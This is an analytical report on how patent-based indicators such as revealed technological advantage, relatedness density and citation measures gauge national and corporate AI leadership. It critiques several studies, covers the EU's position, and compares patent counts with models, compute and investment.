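(The general RTAs are calculated as if the field also makes up 8% of all patents worldwide.) The first row produces break-ins and the second produces break-throughs. Random draws will therefore contain many break-ins, even though the only link between AI and the country's industries in this exercise is that the same country filed the patents.

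In this example, if the country's general portfolio stayed the same and it drew another 100 patents in the next period, 92% of the break-ins would reappear, but only 31% of the break-throughs. With 1,000 patents per draw, nearly all the break-ins would reappear, but only about 3% of the break-throughs. Random sampling alone can produce the main pattern that Leusin and colleagues describe, in which specialisations with a general base last and the others disappear.

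The real break-ins would support their explanation only if they were more common or lasted longer than the random ones. The appendix describes the test as a guard against findings that are "merely the result of random chance", and its output as the basis for the statistical tests that follow. But it reports no comparison of the real and random shares of break-ins or their survival rates, and the regressions it reports contain only the real data. As published, the test therefore supports no conclusion about break-ins.

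In the first interval, Japan had general specialisations in 17 of the 35 fields and specialisations within AI in 16. If those 16 had fallen on fields at random, about 7.8 of them would have been break-ins. Japan had ten, and chance would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. This simpler check is easier to pass than the permutation test because it does not copy Japan's portfolio, but Japan still does not clearly pass it.

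The code for the test also rounds each country's count in each field to a whole number before calculating the RTAs, although a comment beside the line reads "No rounding here". Rounding hardly affects large counts, but in the first interval it could turn 0.4 of a patent into none, or 0.6 into one, and so remove or create a specialisation.

### The regressions

The appendix also uses regressions to look for factors associated with a higher share of break-ins. They cover four countries in nine five-year intervals, which gives 36 observations. The main explanatory variable is each country's relatedness density. The first model compares countries within the same interval, the second adds the numbers of general and AI specialisations, and the third also allows for lasting differences between countries. Leusin and colleagues estimated each model by ordinary regression and again by beta regression,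 which suits shares between 0 and 1. The table gives the estimated effect of one extra point of density, with the standard error in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary regression | Beta regression |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 0.001 (0.005) | 0.018 (0.020) |
| With numbers of specialisations | 0.001 (0.006) | 0.015 (0.025) |
| With country differences | −0.001 (0.006) | −0.004 (0.023) |

An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. The first estimate is a fifth of its standard error, and none of the six is as large as its standard error. Density was not significant to begin with, and its sign changes in the third model, although Leusin and colleagues write in the appendix that it "retains its significance and sign" in the beta regressions. The nine estimates of density in the models of persistence are not significant either.

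This does not show that relatedness is unimportant, because 36 observations could easily miss a link. The standard error in the first model is 0.005, so the results are compatible with a 20-point difference in density raising or lowering the share of break-ins by about 20 percentage points. D'Alessandro and colleagues found a clear link between density and patenting in European regions, but they had well over a million observations.

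Density may also be the wrong variable for the question. In each of the six rows of data in the appendix, it is within five points of the percentage of fields in which the country has a general specialisation. Japan, for example, has a density of 57 in 1974–1978 and general specialisations in 20 of 35 fields, or 57%. At country level, density therefore seems to measure how broad a country's strengths are much more than how close they are to AI.

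The second model has a more basic problem, because its count of AI specialisations includes the break-ins. The model finds that the share of break-ins is 3.6 percentage points higher for each additional AI specialisation, and this result is highly significant. The overlap is visible in the printed data, which record Japan as having one AI specialisation in 1974–1978, when it had one break-in and no break-throughs. The counts for the United States in the same interval and for Japan in 1979–1983 follow the same rule.

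The model is therefore partly circular, because break-ins count towards both the outcome and the number of AI specialisations used to explain it. For a country with 15 general specialisations, each new break-in raises the share of break-ins by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. An effect of 3.6 points per AI specialisation would follow from arithmetic alone if slightly more than half of the added specialisations were break-ins. Including the number of AI specialisations also reduces the estimated difference between the first and last intervals from 67 percentage points to 12. The share of break-ins rose largely because countries became specialised within AI in more fields.

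The models of persistence have the same flaw. One uses the number of break-ins a country kept from the previous interval to explain the number of AI specialisations it kept, and estimates an effect of 1.115 (standard error 0.199). Every break-in a country keeps is also an AI specialisation it keeps, so an effect of about 1 would appear even if break-ins lasted no longer than break-throughs. The estimate is within one standard error of 1, so it does not show that break-ins last longer.

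Some of the 36 observations carry little information. China and South Korea had no AI patents in the first three intervals, so six shares of break-ins are necessarily zero. No country can have kept a specialisation in the first interval, because the data contain no earlier interval. The count models estimate the effects of later intervals relative to this starting point of zero, which is probably why the standard errors for those effects exceed 2,700.

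A more useful analysis would follow each field separately. Four countries, 35 fields and eight transitions between intervals give 1,120 cases. For each field in which a country was specialised within AI, researchers could record whether the specialisation lasted into the next interval. They could then compare how often break-ins and break-throughs lasted with the rates in the random draws.

### The claim that lasting leadership comes from break-ins

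According to the University of Bremen's summary, the published article shows that enduring leadership in AI "predominantly emerges from" break-in paths. In this account, AI links global advances in digital technology with a country's own strengths, and the combination can produce "hybrid giants" that dominate several sectors. The article recommends that governments combine AI with the industries in which their country already stands out, an approach called smart specialisation.

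Part of this is reasonably well supported. AI specialisations increasingly coincide with general ones in both the 35 fields and the narrower subclasses, and all but one of the seven unsupported specialisations in the ten main subclasses disappeared. The explanation is also plausible, since a country with many carmakers has engineers, data and customers for AI in cars. But random draws from a stable portfolio would produce a similar pattern, and the regressions do not distinguish between the two explanations. Leusin and colleagues are more cautious in the draft, writing that their methods do not allow conclusions about causes.

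Inferring lasting leadership from lasting specialisations is harder to defend. A specialisation lasts as long as a country's RTA stays at 1 or more, even if its number of patents falls far behind other countries'. The histories of the four countries do not suggest that early break-ins led to later success. Japan had ten break-ins in the first interval and later lost its place in computer technology. China had none but went on to file more AI patents than any other country, without ever specialising in AI's most central field.

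The claim cannot be tested with these data because Leusin and colleagues selected the four countries for having filed the most AI patents by 2018, so the sample contains no country that failed to become a leader. If Germany, France and Canada had equally high shares of break-ins, break-ins could not explain why the other four lead. A proper test would involve recording the break-ins in, say, 1990 for every country with enough patents at the time, and checking which countries led 20 years later.

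The data also end before generative AI became important, and the last two years before the cut-off are incomplete. During the period covered, inventors often added AI techniques to existing products such as machine tools, cameras and medical scanners, which favours countries with established industries. Large language models are general systems that a few companies develop and many industries then use, so leadership in building them may depend less on a country's other strengths. More recent patents suggest that national differences have persisted. In grants from 2010 to 2023, *Owning the Intelligence* finds that patterns of AI patenting around the world are closer to those of the United States than to China's. Testing whether countries are entering generative AI through their older strengths would require applying the same classification of break-ins and break-throughs to patents filed since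 2018, with search terms that cover the newer technology.

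## Using the indicators to judge where a country could advance: the European Union in 2026

A government deciding where to invest needs to know where its country could advance, as well as where it is already strong. In their June 2026 study for CEPS, Balland and Renda combine RTA, relatedness density and complexity to estimate where the European Union and six other economies could advance. They conclude that AI would be a "moonshot" for Europe, a risky investment with a high potential return, while computer vision and language processing would be much safer.

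### How the chart turns indicators into advice

Balland and Renda used about 7 million patents from RegPat. Three of their 15 technologies cover AI: AI in general, generative AI, and a combined category for computer vision, natural language processing and object recognition. The others include robotics, drones, cloud computing, cybersecurity, semiconductors and quantum technologies.

For each economy, they drew a chart with relatedness density on the horizontal axis and complexity on the vertical axis. The colour of each point shows the economy's RTA in that technology. (Other versions of the chart take the colours from scientific publications or venture capital.) The chart has four quadrants, each with its own advice:

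| | Lower relatedness density | Higher relatedness density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher complexity | Moonshot: high risk, high return | Optimal investment: low risk, high return |
| Lower complexity | Strategic divestment: high risk, low return | Incremental investment: low risk, low return |

Balland and Renda use density as a proxy for feasibility and complexity as a proxy for economic value. They estimate complexity from how quickly a technology's presence falls off from one leading location to the next. They prefer this to the standard complexity index because it is more robust for small technologies.

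Complexity is a property of the technology, so a technology should sit at the same height on every country's chart. Japan is one of the world's strongest countries in robotics, but robotics falls mainly in Japan's "incremental" quadrant because part of the field scores low on complexity. The advice implied by that quadrant would be poor if robotics scored low only because many places have mastered a difficult technology.

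### The EU and six other economies

For the EU, the optimal quadrant contains the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial devices connected to networks), quantum technologies, and computer vision and language processing. Satellite connectivity falls partly inside it. The moonshots are AI, generative AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and mobile networks.

The other economies differ widely:

| | AI and generative AI | Computer vision and language | Internet of Things |
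|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Optimal | Optimal | Moonshot |
| South Korea | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| India | Optimal | – | Optimal |
| Canada | Optimal | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Japan | Moonshot | Moonshot | Optimal |
| United Kingdom | Moonshot | Optimal | Optimal |
| European Union | Moonshot | Optimal | Optimal |

Balland and Renda do not draw a chart for China, and their discussion of India does not place computer vision and language processing.

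In each of the seven economies, AI, generative AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and mobile networks all fall in the same quadrant. They are optimal in the United States, South Korea, India and Canada, and moonshots in Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. The five technologies probably have many of the same neighbours, so a country specialised in those neighbours scores well on all five. The EU's five moonshots are therefore largely a single finding, which suggests that the EU lacks a group of related strengths in digital technology.

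A technology's quadrant is also a poor guide to how much a country has already achieved in it. The United States has about 29% of the patents in AI and about 29% of those in quantum technologies, the largest share of any economy in each, so its RTAs in the two must be almost the same. Yet for the United States, AI falls in the optimal investment quadrant and quantum in the moonshot quadrant.

Balland and Renda do not always keep to this distinction. They describe moonshots as technologies in which a country does not seem to have a comparative advantage, although the horizontal axis measures density, not RTA. Their closing table lists AI and cybersecurity among the United Kingdom's technological specialisations, but their UK chart places both among its moonshots.

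### Why computer vision is promising and AI is a moonshot

Most definitions of AI, including those of WIPO and the US patent office, cover computer vision and language processing. It is therefore odd that these two fields look promising for the EU while success in AI itself looks unlikely.

Europe's record in the two categories does not explain the difference. The EU has 11.16% of the patents in computer vision and language processing, about 11% in generative AI and 10.75% in AI. Its RTA in computer vision and language processing is therefore only about 4% higher than its RTA in AI, while its 22.7% share of drone patents gives it an RTA in drones more than twice its RTA in AI.

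The explanation must lie mostly in the neighbouring technologies. Suppose computer vision has six related fields: cameras, sensors, robotics, cars, cloud computing and software. A country specialised in the first four has a density of 4/6, or 67%, if all six count equally. Suppose AI in general is related to robotics, cars, cloud computing, software, cybersecurity and chips. The same country is specialised in only two of these, so its density is 33%. If researchers merged the two categories, the combined field would have eight neighbours, and the country's density would be 50%. Redrawing the boundary could therefore change the advice even though the country's patents and skills stayed the same.

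The combined category may also hide differences between its technologies. A camera system that inspects car parts is close to European manufacturing, while a system that answers questions in plain language is probably closer to cloud computing and software. Averaging the two could make language processing look safer for Europe than it is. A patent on a large language model could also count as both generative AI and language processing, and so fall under both "moonshot" and "optimal investment".

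The simplest check would be to redraw the charts twice, once with vision and language as separate categories and once with all the AI categories merged. If AI moved to another quadrant, the advice would depend more on how the categories are defined than on Europe's abilities.

The charts also pool patents from 2010 to 2024, so they show Europe's average position over those 15 years. A strength that Europe gained or lost recently would have only a limited effect on them.

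### Integration across techniques, functions and applications

In the Luiss University working paper *European Sovereignty in Artificial Intelligence*, Dibiaggio, Nesta and Vannuccini (2024) ask whether a country's AI strengths fit together. They divide AI into techniques (such as neural networks), functions (such as computer vision) and applications (such as transport). A country that is strong in a technique but not in the functions that use it may have to rely on other countries to turn its ideas into products.

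They used 1,415,828 AI patents from 1990 to 2021, which they assigned to countries mainly by inventors' addresses. They first scored how well each pair of categories fits together, with a positive score for pairs that share patents more often than chance would predict. The integration score for an application has two parts:

Integration = sum over techniques (fit with functions × technique's share of patents) + sum over functions (fit with the application × function's share of patents)

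Only the techniques and functions in which the country is specialised count.

To illustrate the second part, suppose computer vision makes up 40% of patents and has a fit of 3 with transport, control methods make up 20% and have a fit of 2, and speech recognition makes up 10% and has a fit of −1. A country specialised in vision and speech scores 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1, or 1.1. Specialising in control as well would raise its score to 1.5. Its specialisation in speech lowers the score because speech and transport rarely go together.

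India had the highest average integration. China reached about 80% of India's level and the United States about 60%. The EU ranked 17th of 20 entries, which included the EU and the euro area as single entries, and South Korea ranked last. Italy was the most integrated country in Europe, while France and Germany lowered the European average.

The score does not measure how much a country invents. India has fewer AI patents than France or Canada. South Korea has the lowest score but more AI patents per inhabitant than any country except Israel, so integration is probably not necessary for producing AI inventions.

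Dibiaggio and colleagues found that countries with higher integration in an application tended to file more patents in it the following year. This held after they controlled for existing patents, publications, specialisation, income and population, and for lasting differences between countries and applications. But the model explained 19.7% of the variation within countries and applications with or without integration, so integration helps very little in predicting which countries will patent more.

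### AI patents as a resource in trade

*Comparative Advantage in AI* (Menghrajani, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies the Heckscher-Ohlin-Vanek theory of trade. The theory predicts that countries export goods that rely on the resources they have in abundance. A country with plenty of capital, for example, should export goods that take a lot of capital to make. Menghrajani treats accumulated patents as another such resource, alongside labour and capital.

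The thesis covers 45 countries and 64 industries from 2010 to 2021. It counts international (PCT) applications that entered the national stage in at least one country, assigns them by the applicant's address, and reduces the value of older patents by 15% a year. Menghrajani divided the patents among industries, calculated the number per euro of each industry's output, and used trade tables to follow them through supply chains. For example, the method credits an exported car with a small share of the patents of both the car industry and the chip industry that supplied its parts.

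A country's "consumption" of patents is its own stock minus the net amount it exports in this way. The final measure is:

Relative abundance = (AI patents ÷ other patents in production) ÷ (AI patents ÷ other patents in consumption)

Suppose a country has 100 AI patents and 2,000 others, and through trade it exports a net 10 AI patents and none of the others. Its ratio of AI patents to other patents is 100/2,000, or 0.050, in production and 90/2,000, or 0.045, in consumption. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a relative abundance of 1.11, which counts as a comparative advantage because it is above 1.

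The results for 2021 were 1.207 for China, 1.199 for South Korea, 1.075 for the United States, 1.002 for Japan and 0.859 for the EU. The EU's result is below 1, which means that the goods and services Europeans consume depend more on AI, relative to other technology, than those they produce. The EU was close to 1 in 2010 but declined from 2012, most steeply until 2019. The Netherlands, Sweden and Finland stayed close to 1, while Germany, France and Italy were below it by the end of the period.

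The EU's result is stable. It stayed between 0.853 and 0.874 when Menghrajani removed one industry at a time. With depreciation rates from 0% to 30%, it stayed between 0.851 and 0.870, whether or not the data included PCT applications that had not reached the national stage.

The theory also correctly predicted whether countries were net exporters or net importers of AI patents in 93% of cases. This is weaker support than it appears, because the predictions and the measurements both start from the same patent stocks. The method also assumes that every euro of an industry's output carries the same number of patents, so a kitchen radio and an AI chip of equal value would count the same if both came from the same country's electronics industry.

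A country can have a high ratio without leading in AI. China had the highest ratio in 2021, which means only that its position was stronger in AI than in other technologies. Menghrajani shows that China's share of the world's AI patents was still smaller than its share of world consumption, so under the theory, China should be a net importer of AI patents.

### What the three measures say about Europe

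The table compares the three sets of results.

| | Quadrant for AI, 2010–2024 | Integration, 1990–2021 (rank out of 20) | Relative abundance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Optimal | 1 | – |
| China | – | 2 | 1.207 |
| United States | Optimal | 3 | 1.075 |
| Canada | Optimal | 6 | – |
| Japan | Moonshot | 7 | 1.002 |
| United Kingdom | Moonshot | 16 | – |
| European Union | Moonshot | 17 | 0.859 |
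| South Korea | Optimal | 20 | 1.199 |

All three measures place the EU in a weak position, although it ranks third in number of AI patents, behind China and the United States, in the data of Dibiaggio and colleagues. The EU has few of the strengths that usually surround AI, its AI strengths do not fit together well, and AI makes up a smaller share of its patents than of the patents behind the goods it consumes. The measures place the United States fairly well. Their results differ most for South Korea, which does very well on two measures and comes last on the third.

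The indicators also give conflicting results within Europe. Italy is the most integrated European country but had no comparative advantage in AI at any point from 2010 to 2021, so these studies could support either optimism or alarm about its position.

The three studies' agreement about the EU as a whole is useful evidence, but the studies are not independent of one another. All three rely on patents, so they share any bias in what European inventors choose to patent. Two of them, by Dibiaggio and colleagues and by Menghrajani, also identify AI with search rules that WIPO developed. If those rules favour computing, as WIPO's 2019 method does, both studies could miss some of the AI in European cars and machinery.

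### From what usually happens to what pays

Relatedness density describes where countries usually succeed. Advice on where to invest also requires an estimate of what success would be worth, and of how much difference public money would make. In this invented example, success in either field would be worth €10 billion:

| | Chance of success without support | Chance of success with support | Expected gain from support |
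|---|---|---|---|
| Related field | 60% | 65% | €0.5 billion |
| Distant field | 5% | 15% | €1 billion |

The related field is far more likely to succeed, but companies would probably have entered it without support. Support for the distant field is worth twice as much. But if support raised the distant field's chances only from 5% to 7%, the gain would fall to €0.2 billion and the related field would be the better choice. Density helps estimate the first column of figures, but the decision depends on the second, which density does not provide.

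The first argument for building on strengths is that it is more likely to succeed. Chun and colleagues and D'Alessandro and colleagues both found that places do better in fields close to their existing strengths. A company entering a related field can hire engineers, find suppliers and sell to customers who are already nearby. A country entering a distant field may have to develop the workforce, suppliers and customers all at once, and a government that pays for a failed attempt has less money left for the next one.

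However, export history suggests that countries can benefit from entering activities unrelated to their existing ones. *Shooting High or Low* (2018) finds that countries usually enter related activities, but that those entering more unrelated ones later grew about 0.5% a year faster. This difference remained after controlling for initial income, economic complexity and human capital. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a research review, reports that the evidence covers 93 countries from 1965 to 2014, and that unrelated moves were more common where human capital was high.

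This evidence applies only loosely to Europe. Countries at an intermediate stage of development made most of the leaps into unrelated activities, while rich and poor countries mostly entered related ones. The result also covers only countries whose leaps succeeded, so it leaves out the losses from failed attempts. Countries with good prospects may also be more willing to take risks, so some of the extra growth might have occurred without the leaps.

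A mathematical argument for some leaps does not depend on this history. Density changes whenever a country enters a new field, so always choosing the closest field can be slower than choosing one that makes others easier to enter. *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* (2022) uses this result to argue against focusing only on relatedness. Suppose a country can try to enter one field at a time and has a 25% chance each year of succeeding in cybersecurity and a 20% chance in cloud computing. Success in cloud computing would raise its chance in cybersecurity to 50%, but success in cybersecurity would not help with cloud computing. Entering both fields would take an average of 4 + 5 = 9 years if the country started with cybersecurity, the closer field, and 5 + 2 = 7 years if it started with cloud computing.

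This argument applies especially well to AI, which has the most links to the other 14 technologies in Balland and Renda's network. Becoming specialised in AI would therefore raise Europe's density in many of them. Balland and Renda recommend targeted investment in AI rather than staying out of it, partly because weakness in AI could harm European robotics and the Internet of Things.

*The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* favours dividing money between related and distant fields, in proportions that depend on how complex the economy already is. A four-quadrant chart cannot set those proportions, because it shows each technology separately and leaves out what each would make possible later. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) replaces visual inspection of such charts with an optimisation procedure. The procedure's recommendations differed substantially from those based on the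 charts and made better use of an economy's existing abilities.

Foreign partners might reduce the risk of a leap. Balland and Renda looked for countries with AI-related specialisations that the EU lacks. The United States was the best match, and Canada, India and South Korea also did well. These are the same four countries for which AI is an optimal investment, as expected, because both measures are higher for countries with strengths close to AI. Dibiaggio and colleagues found that countries with more international collaboration had higher integration but produced fewer AI patents than otherwise similar countries. They suggest that countries may do best to learn from foreign partners first and then rely more on local ones.

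Europe may be able to pursue AI and its older industries together. In transport, from 2011 to 2021, it had an integration score of 0.499, higher than the United States or China had in any of their five main applications. Almost all of that score (0.494) came from the link between functions and transport, and only 0.005 from the link between techniques and functions. AI for vehicles therefore builds on a European strength, while developing the underlying techniques would take Europe much further from what it already does well.

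## Checking patent indicators against other evidence of AI leadership

Patents are only one kind of evidence about AI, and countries rank differently on the others. For their CEPS study, Balland and Renda calculated each economy's share of the world's AI patents, scientific publications and venture capital (money that investors put into young companies). The patents cover 2010 to 2024, and the other two series run from 2010 to May 2025:

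| | Patents | Publications | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.3% | 14.4% | 68.5% |
| China | 27.5% | 20.4% | about 7% |
| Japan | 11.5% | 2.4% | under 1% |
| European Union | 10.75% | 16.7% | about 7% |

The United States ranks first in patents and capital but third in publications, where China leads. The small gap between the two countries in patents depends on using RegPat, which leaves out inventions protected only in China.

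Japan's share of patents is almost five times its share of publications. Balland and Renda attribute this to Japanese companies and laboratories, which often prioritise applied development over academic papers. Europe has the opposite pattern, because its universities publish a great deal of research that does not lead to patents. Japan therefore ranks ahead of the EU by patents but far behind it by publications.

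The venture capital figures leave out what large companies spend on their own research, so they are a poor measure of AI activity in countries such as Japan, where established corporations do most of the work. They also depend on where start-ups register. In generative AI, Singapore ranks first, followed by the United Kingdom, Australia, Taiwan and Japan. Balland and Renda attribute Singapore's position to the many Asian start-ups that choose it as their official headquarters. But this does not explain why the United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, is missing from the top five, so the ranking is probably unreliable.

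### Models, computing capacity and talent

In December 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American models by some months.

This order has been stable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one capability score, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

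The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. In March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire describes it as probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the American and British governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

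Counting notable AI models gives a similar ranking of countries. Stanford HAI lists 50 released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. China's total doubled in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

The American lead is much larger in money and computing. The Next Web, also drawing on Stanford's figures, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Including state funding, which matters more in China, would narrow the gap. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. This is a crude measure of computing capacity, because one large site can hold more AI chips than hundreds of small ones. Spending may be a better guide. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026) cites an estimate that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle)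 will spend $741 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025.

The United States also has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. Patent counts would reflect this change late. If counts are based on inventors' addresses, an engineer who stays in Beijing instead of moving to California adds to China's total only after making an invention, applying for a patent and waiting 18 months for publication.

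### Whether patents would have picked out the leaders

At the country level, simple patent counts match other evidence of AI leadership fairly well. They put the United States and China in the top two places, although counts of all grants put China first and the best models are American. Citations to patents and the RegPat data both put the United States ahead.

Specialisation is a worse guide to AI leadership. *Owning the Intelligence* calculates RTA for AI as a whole and finds that China, Japan and the EU are not specialised in it, while Israel and Ireland are strongly specialised. Anyone using this measure to find the makers of the best open-weight models would have ruled out China. This is probably because RTA removes the effect of size, which is a large part of what makes China and the United States important in AI. According to Fang and colleagues, the Chinese patent office granted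 183,302 AI patents in 2023, nearly four times the American office's 48,197, but AI made up 20.5% of all patents granted in China and 21.2% in the United States. If these were the only two patent offices, China's RTA in AI would be 0.99 and the American one 1.03.

For companies, patent counts are a poor guide. IFI Claims gives these worldwide figures for AI applications in 2025:

| Company | Country | AI patent applications, 2025 |
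|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 2,162 |
| Huawei | China | 1,822 |
| Google | United States | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 |
| Anthropic | United States | 8 |
| xAI | United States | none found |
| DeepSeek | China | none found |

Of the three companies at the top, only Google also makes some of the world's strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic together filed 43 applications, about 0.02% of the worldwide total. Samsung filed 50 times as many as the two combined. Many applications from 2025 were still unpublished when IFI released these figures in mid-2026, and American law lets applicants who file only in the United States keep an application secret until it is granted. The true numbers are therefore probably higher, but the delay also affects Samsung and cannot explain a gap this large.

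Other counts of the model developers' patents are also small, though they differ. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* credits OpenAI with 35 filings in total by late 2025, while IFI gives the same number for 2025 alone. PatentVest, a patent research company, finds that OpenAI owns 69 patent families, 49 of which it filed itself and the rest of which it acquired by buying other companies. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* counts 39 for Anthropic. By WIPO's count, Google has 1,083 generative AI patent families, Microsoft 865 and IBM 821.

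According to IFI, Nvidia (225), Google (222) and Microsoft (217) had the most patent applications for AI agents in 2025, even though agents are a main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor who chose AI companies by their patents would have found Google but missed OpenAI and Anthropic, its two closest rivals.

The long-run rankings by Fang and colleagues give a similar result. The five companies with the most AI patents from the American office are IBM, Microsoft, Canon, Google and Samsung. The leaders at the Chinese office are Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the electricity company State Grid and Zhejiang University. Alibaba, which makes widely used open-weight models, ranks tenth there. The data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded, so neither could have appeared. OpenAI was already eight years old by then, but it is not in the top five at either office.

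### Why patent counts miss much of AI

The model developers have low patent counts mostly by choice. Patents suit training methods poorly because they require the owner to publish how the invention works. A rival could then use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner would struggle to detect the copying. Keeping the method secret avoids this disclosure and has no time limit, though it gives no protection if a rival discovers the same method independently.

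WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The company's patents cover products and features, such as image generation and text editing, and PatentVest finds none on model architecture, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or alignment methods. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only for defence. xAI avoids patents for a different reason. IFI quotes its owner, Elon Musk, as saying "patents are for the weak". In Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), an IFI manager says strategies range from large portfolios to a few defensive patents or heavier reliance on trade secrets. Because most of the leading closed models are American, patent indicators make the United States look weaker than it is by leaving out trade secrets.

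Open publication lowers patent counts. Once researchers have described an idea in a paper, nobody else can validly patent it, and in Europe the researchers usually lose the right to do so themselves. Companies that release model weights also give up some of the control that a patent is meant to provide. Patent counts therefore understate the AI strength of the EU, the Chinese companies that release open models, and India, which produces around 7% of AI publications. They overstate the strength of Japan, where companies patent far more than they publish.

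Copyright protects code automatically and for free as soon as a programmer writes it, so a company can own valuable software without appearing in any patent database. The protection is narrow, because a rival can write different code that does the same thing. This gap in patent data matters most for countries strong in software, such as the United States and India, and least for makers of cars and electronics.

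The law also limits which software a company can patent. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", so an applicant must show that the software solves a technical problem. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Under both rules, an algorithm that steers a robot or sharpens a camera's image is easier to patent than a better way of training a general model. This favours countries that put AI into devices, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, and may help explain why Samsung and Canon rank high.

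Finally, patent counts measure inventions, but not the chips, data and electricity needed to build a frontier model. A company that buys 100,000 AI chips adds nothing to its country's patent count. Leaving out chips understates the position of the United States, which has the most data centres and whose export controls restrict China's access to the best processors. It also understates the importance of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Leaving out electricity understates the position of China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. Leaving out data probably understates the position of countries with large online platforms, though this effect is harder to assign to a country because developers everywhere can collect text from the public web.

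Most of these omissions make the United States look weaker in AI than it is, and several make Japan and South Korea look stronger. The effect on China is mixed because patent counts leave out its open models and electricity supply but include many patents that applicants may have filed to collect subsidies or meet targets.

### The market value of Chinese and American AI patents

Fang and colleagues used share prices to test whether China's AI patents have economic value. Their method, which Kogan and co-authors published in 2017, estimates a patent's value from how the owner's shares move relative to the market in the days around the grant. For example, if a company worth $10 billion receives three patents on the same day and its shares rise by 0.3% more than the market, that extra rise is worth $30 million, or $10 million per patent. The full method then adjusts for ordinary price movements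 and for investors having partly expected the grant.

Fang and colleagues used Kogan and co-authors' existing estimates of patent value for American companies and calculated new ones for listed Chinese companies. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than the country's other patents, and this held in all seven branches of AI. The difference was largest in machine learning, planning and language processing in the United States, and in language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. Patents of all kinds were worth more in the United States, where companies have higher market values.

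The premium is evidence against the view that subsidies explain most of China's AI patents, because investors have little reason to pay more for a company that has only met a filing target. But there are three reasons for caution:

- The method of Kogan and co-authors assumes that every patent has a positive value. It can show that some patents are worth more than others, but it cannot show what share are worthless.
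- The comparison uses averages, which a few very valuable patents can raise. Because the method multiplies the price rise by the company's size, AI patents will also look more valuable if large companies such as Tencent hold more of them. Comparing AI patents with other patents of the same company would remove this effect.
- Patents help Chinese companies qualify for a lower rate of corporate tax. Investors may be responding partly to the tax saving instead of the invention.

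The premium also covers only listed companies. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary by Stanford's research centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), extends it to patents held by universities and state-owned companies. Fang and colleagues make a similar claim in their conclusion and in their article for VoxChina. Some state-owned companies are listed, but universities have no share price, so the method cannot value their patents.

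### Who cites the patents of universities and state companies

Fang and colleagues used citations to assess the patents of universities and state-owned companies, because patents that private companies build on probably contain useful knowledge. They calculated how often each type of owner cites the patents of each type, adjusted for how many patents each type holds, and scaled the results to add up to 1. Chinese private companies scored 0.467 for citing other private companies' AI patents, 0.321 for state-owned companies' and 0.212 for those of universities and research institutes.

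Fang and colleagues add the last two figures to get 0.533, and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on one another's. This does not follow, because it compares the combined score of two groups with the score of one. If private companies ignored who owned a patent, each score would be 0.333 and the state sector's total would be 0.667. The actual total is lower, so private companies favour one another's patents.

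Dividing the scores gives a clearer comparison. The table shows how often companies cite a patent from each group, as a percentage of how often they cite one from a private company (or, in the United States, from any company):

| Citing companies | Owner of the cited patent | AI | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese private companies | State-owned companies | 69% | 57% |
| Chinese private companies | Universities and institutes | 45% | 41% |
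| American companies | Universities and institutes | 90% | 85% |

Private companies in China use the state sector's AI patents, and use them relatively more than its other patents, so those AI patents are unlikely to be mostly worthless. But an AI patent from a Chinese university receives less than half as many citations from private companies as one from a Chinese private company. In the United States, a university's AI patent receives almost as many as a company's.

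Fang and colleagues describe the two countries in nearly the opposite way, portraying American universities as an "ivory tower" and Chinese ones as closely linked to industry. American universities do rarely cite companies' patents, and Chinese universities cite them more often. But the description does not fit the citations companies make, which are the better test of whether academic patents are useful to industry.

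### Dependence between the two countries

Fang and colleagues also measured how much Chinese and American inventors rely on each other. For Chinese patents, the formula is:

Reliance on the United States = (citations of US patents ÷ number of US patents available) ÷ (citations of Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents available)

If Chinese AI patents cite American patents 300 times and Chinese ones 400 times, and there are 3 million American and 2 million Chinese patents to cite, the result is (300 ÷ 3 million) ÷ (400 ÷ 2 million), or 0.5. In this example, Chinese AI patents cite the average American patent half as often as the average Chinese one. Dividing by the number of available patents prevents China's rapid growth in patenting from looking like a change in reliance.

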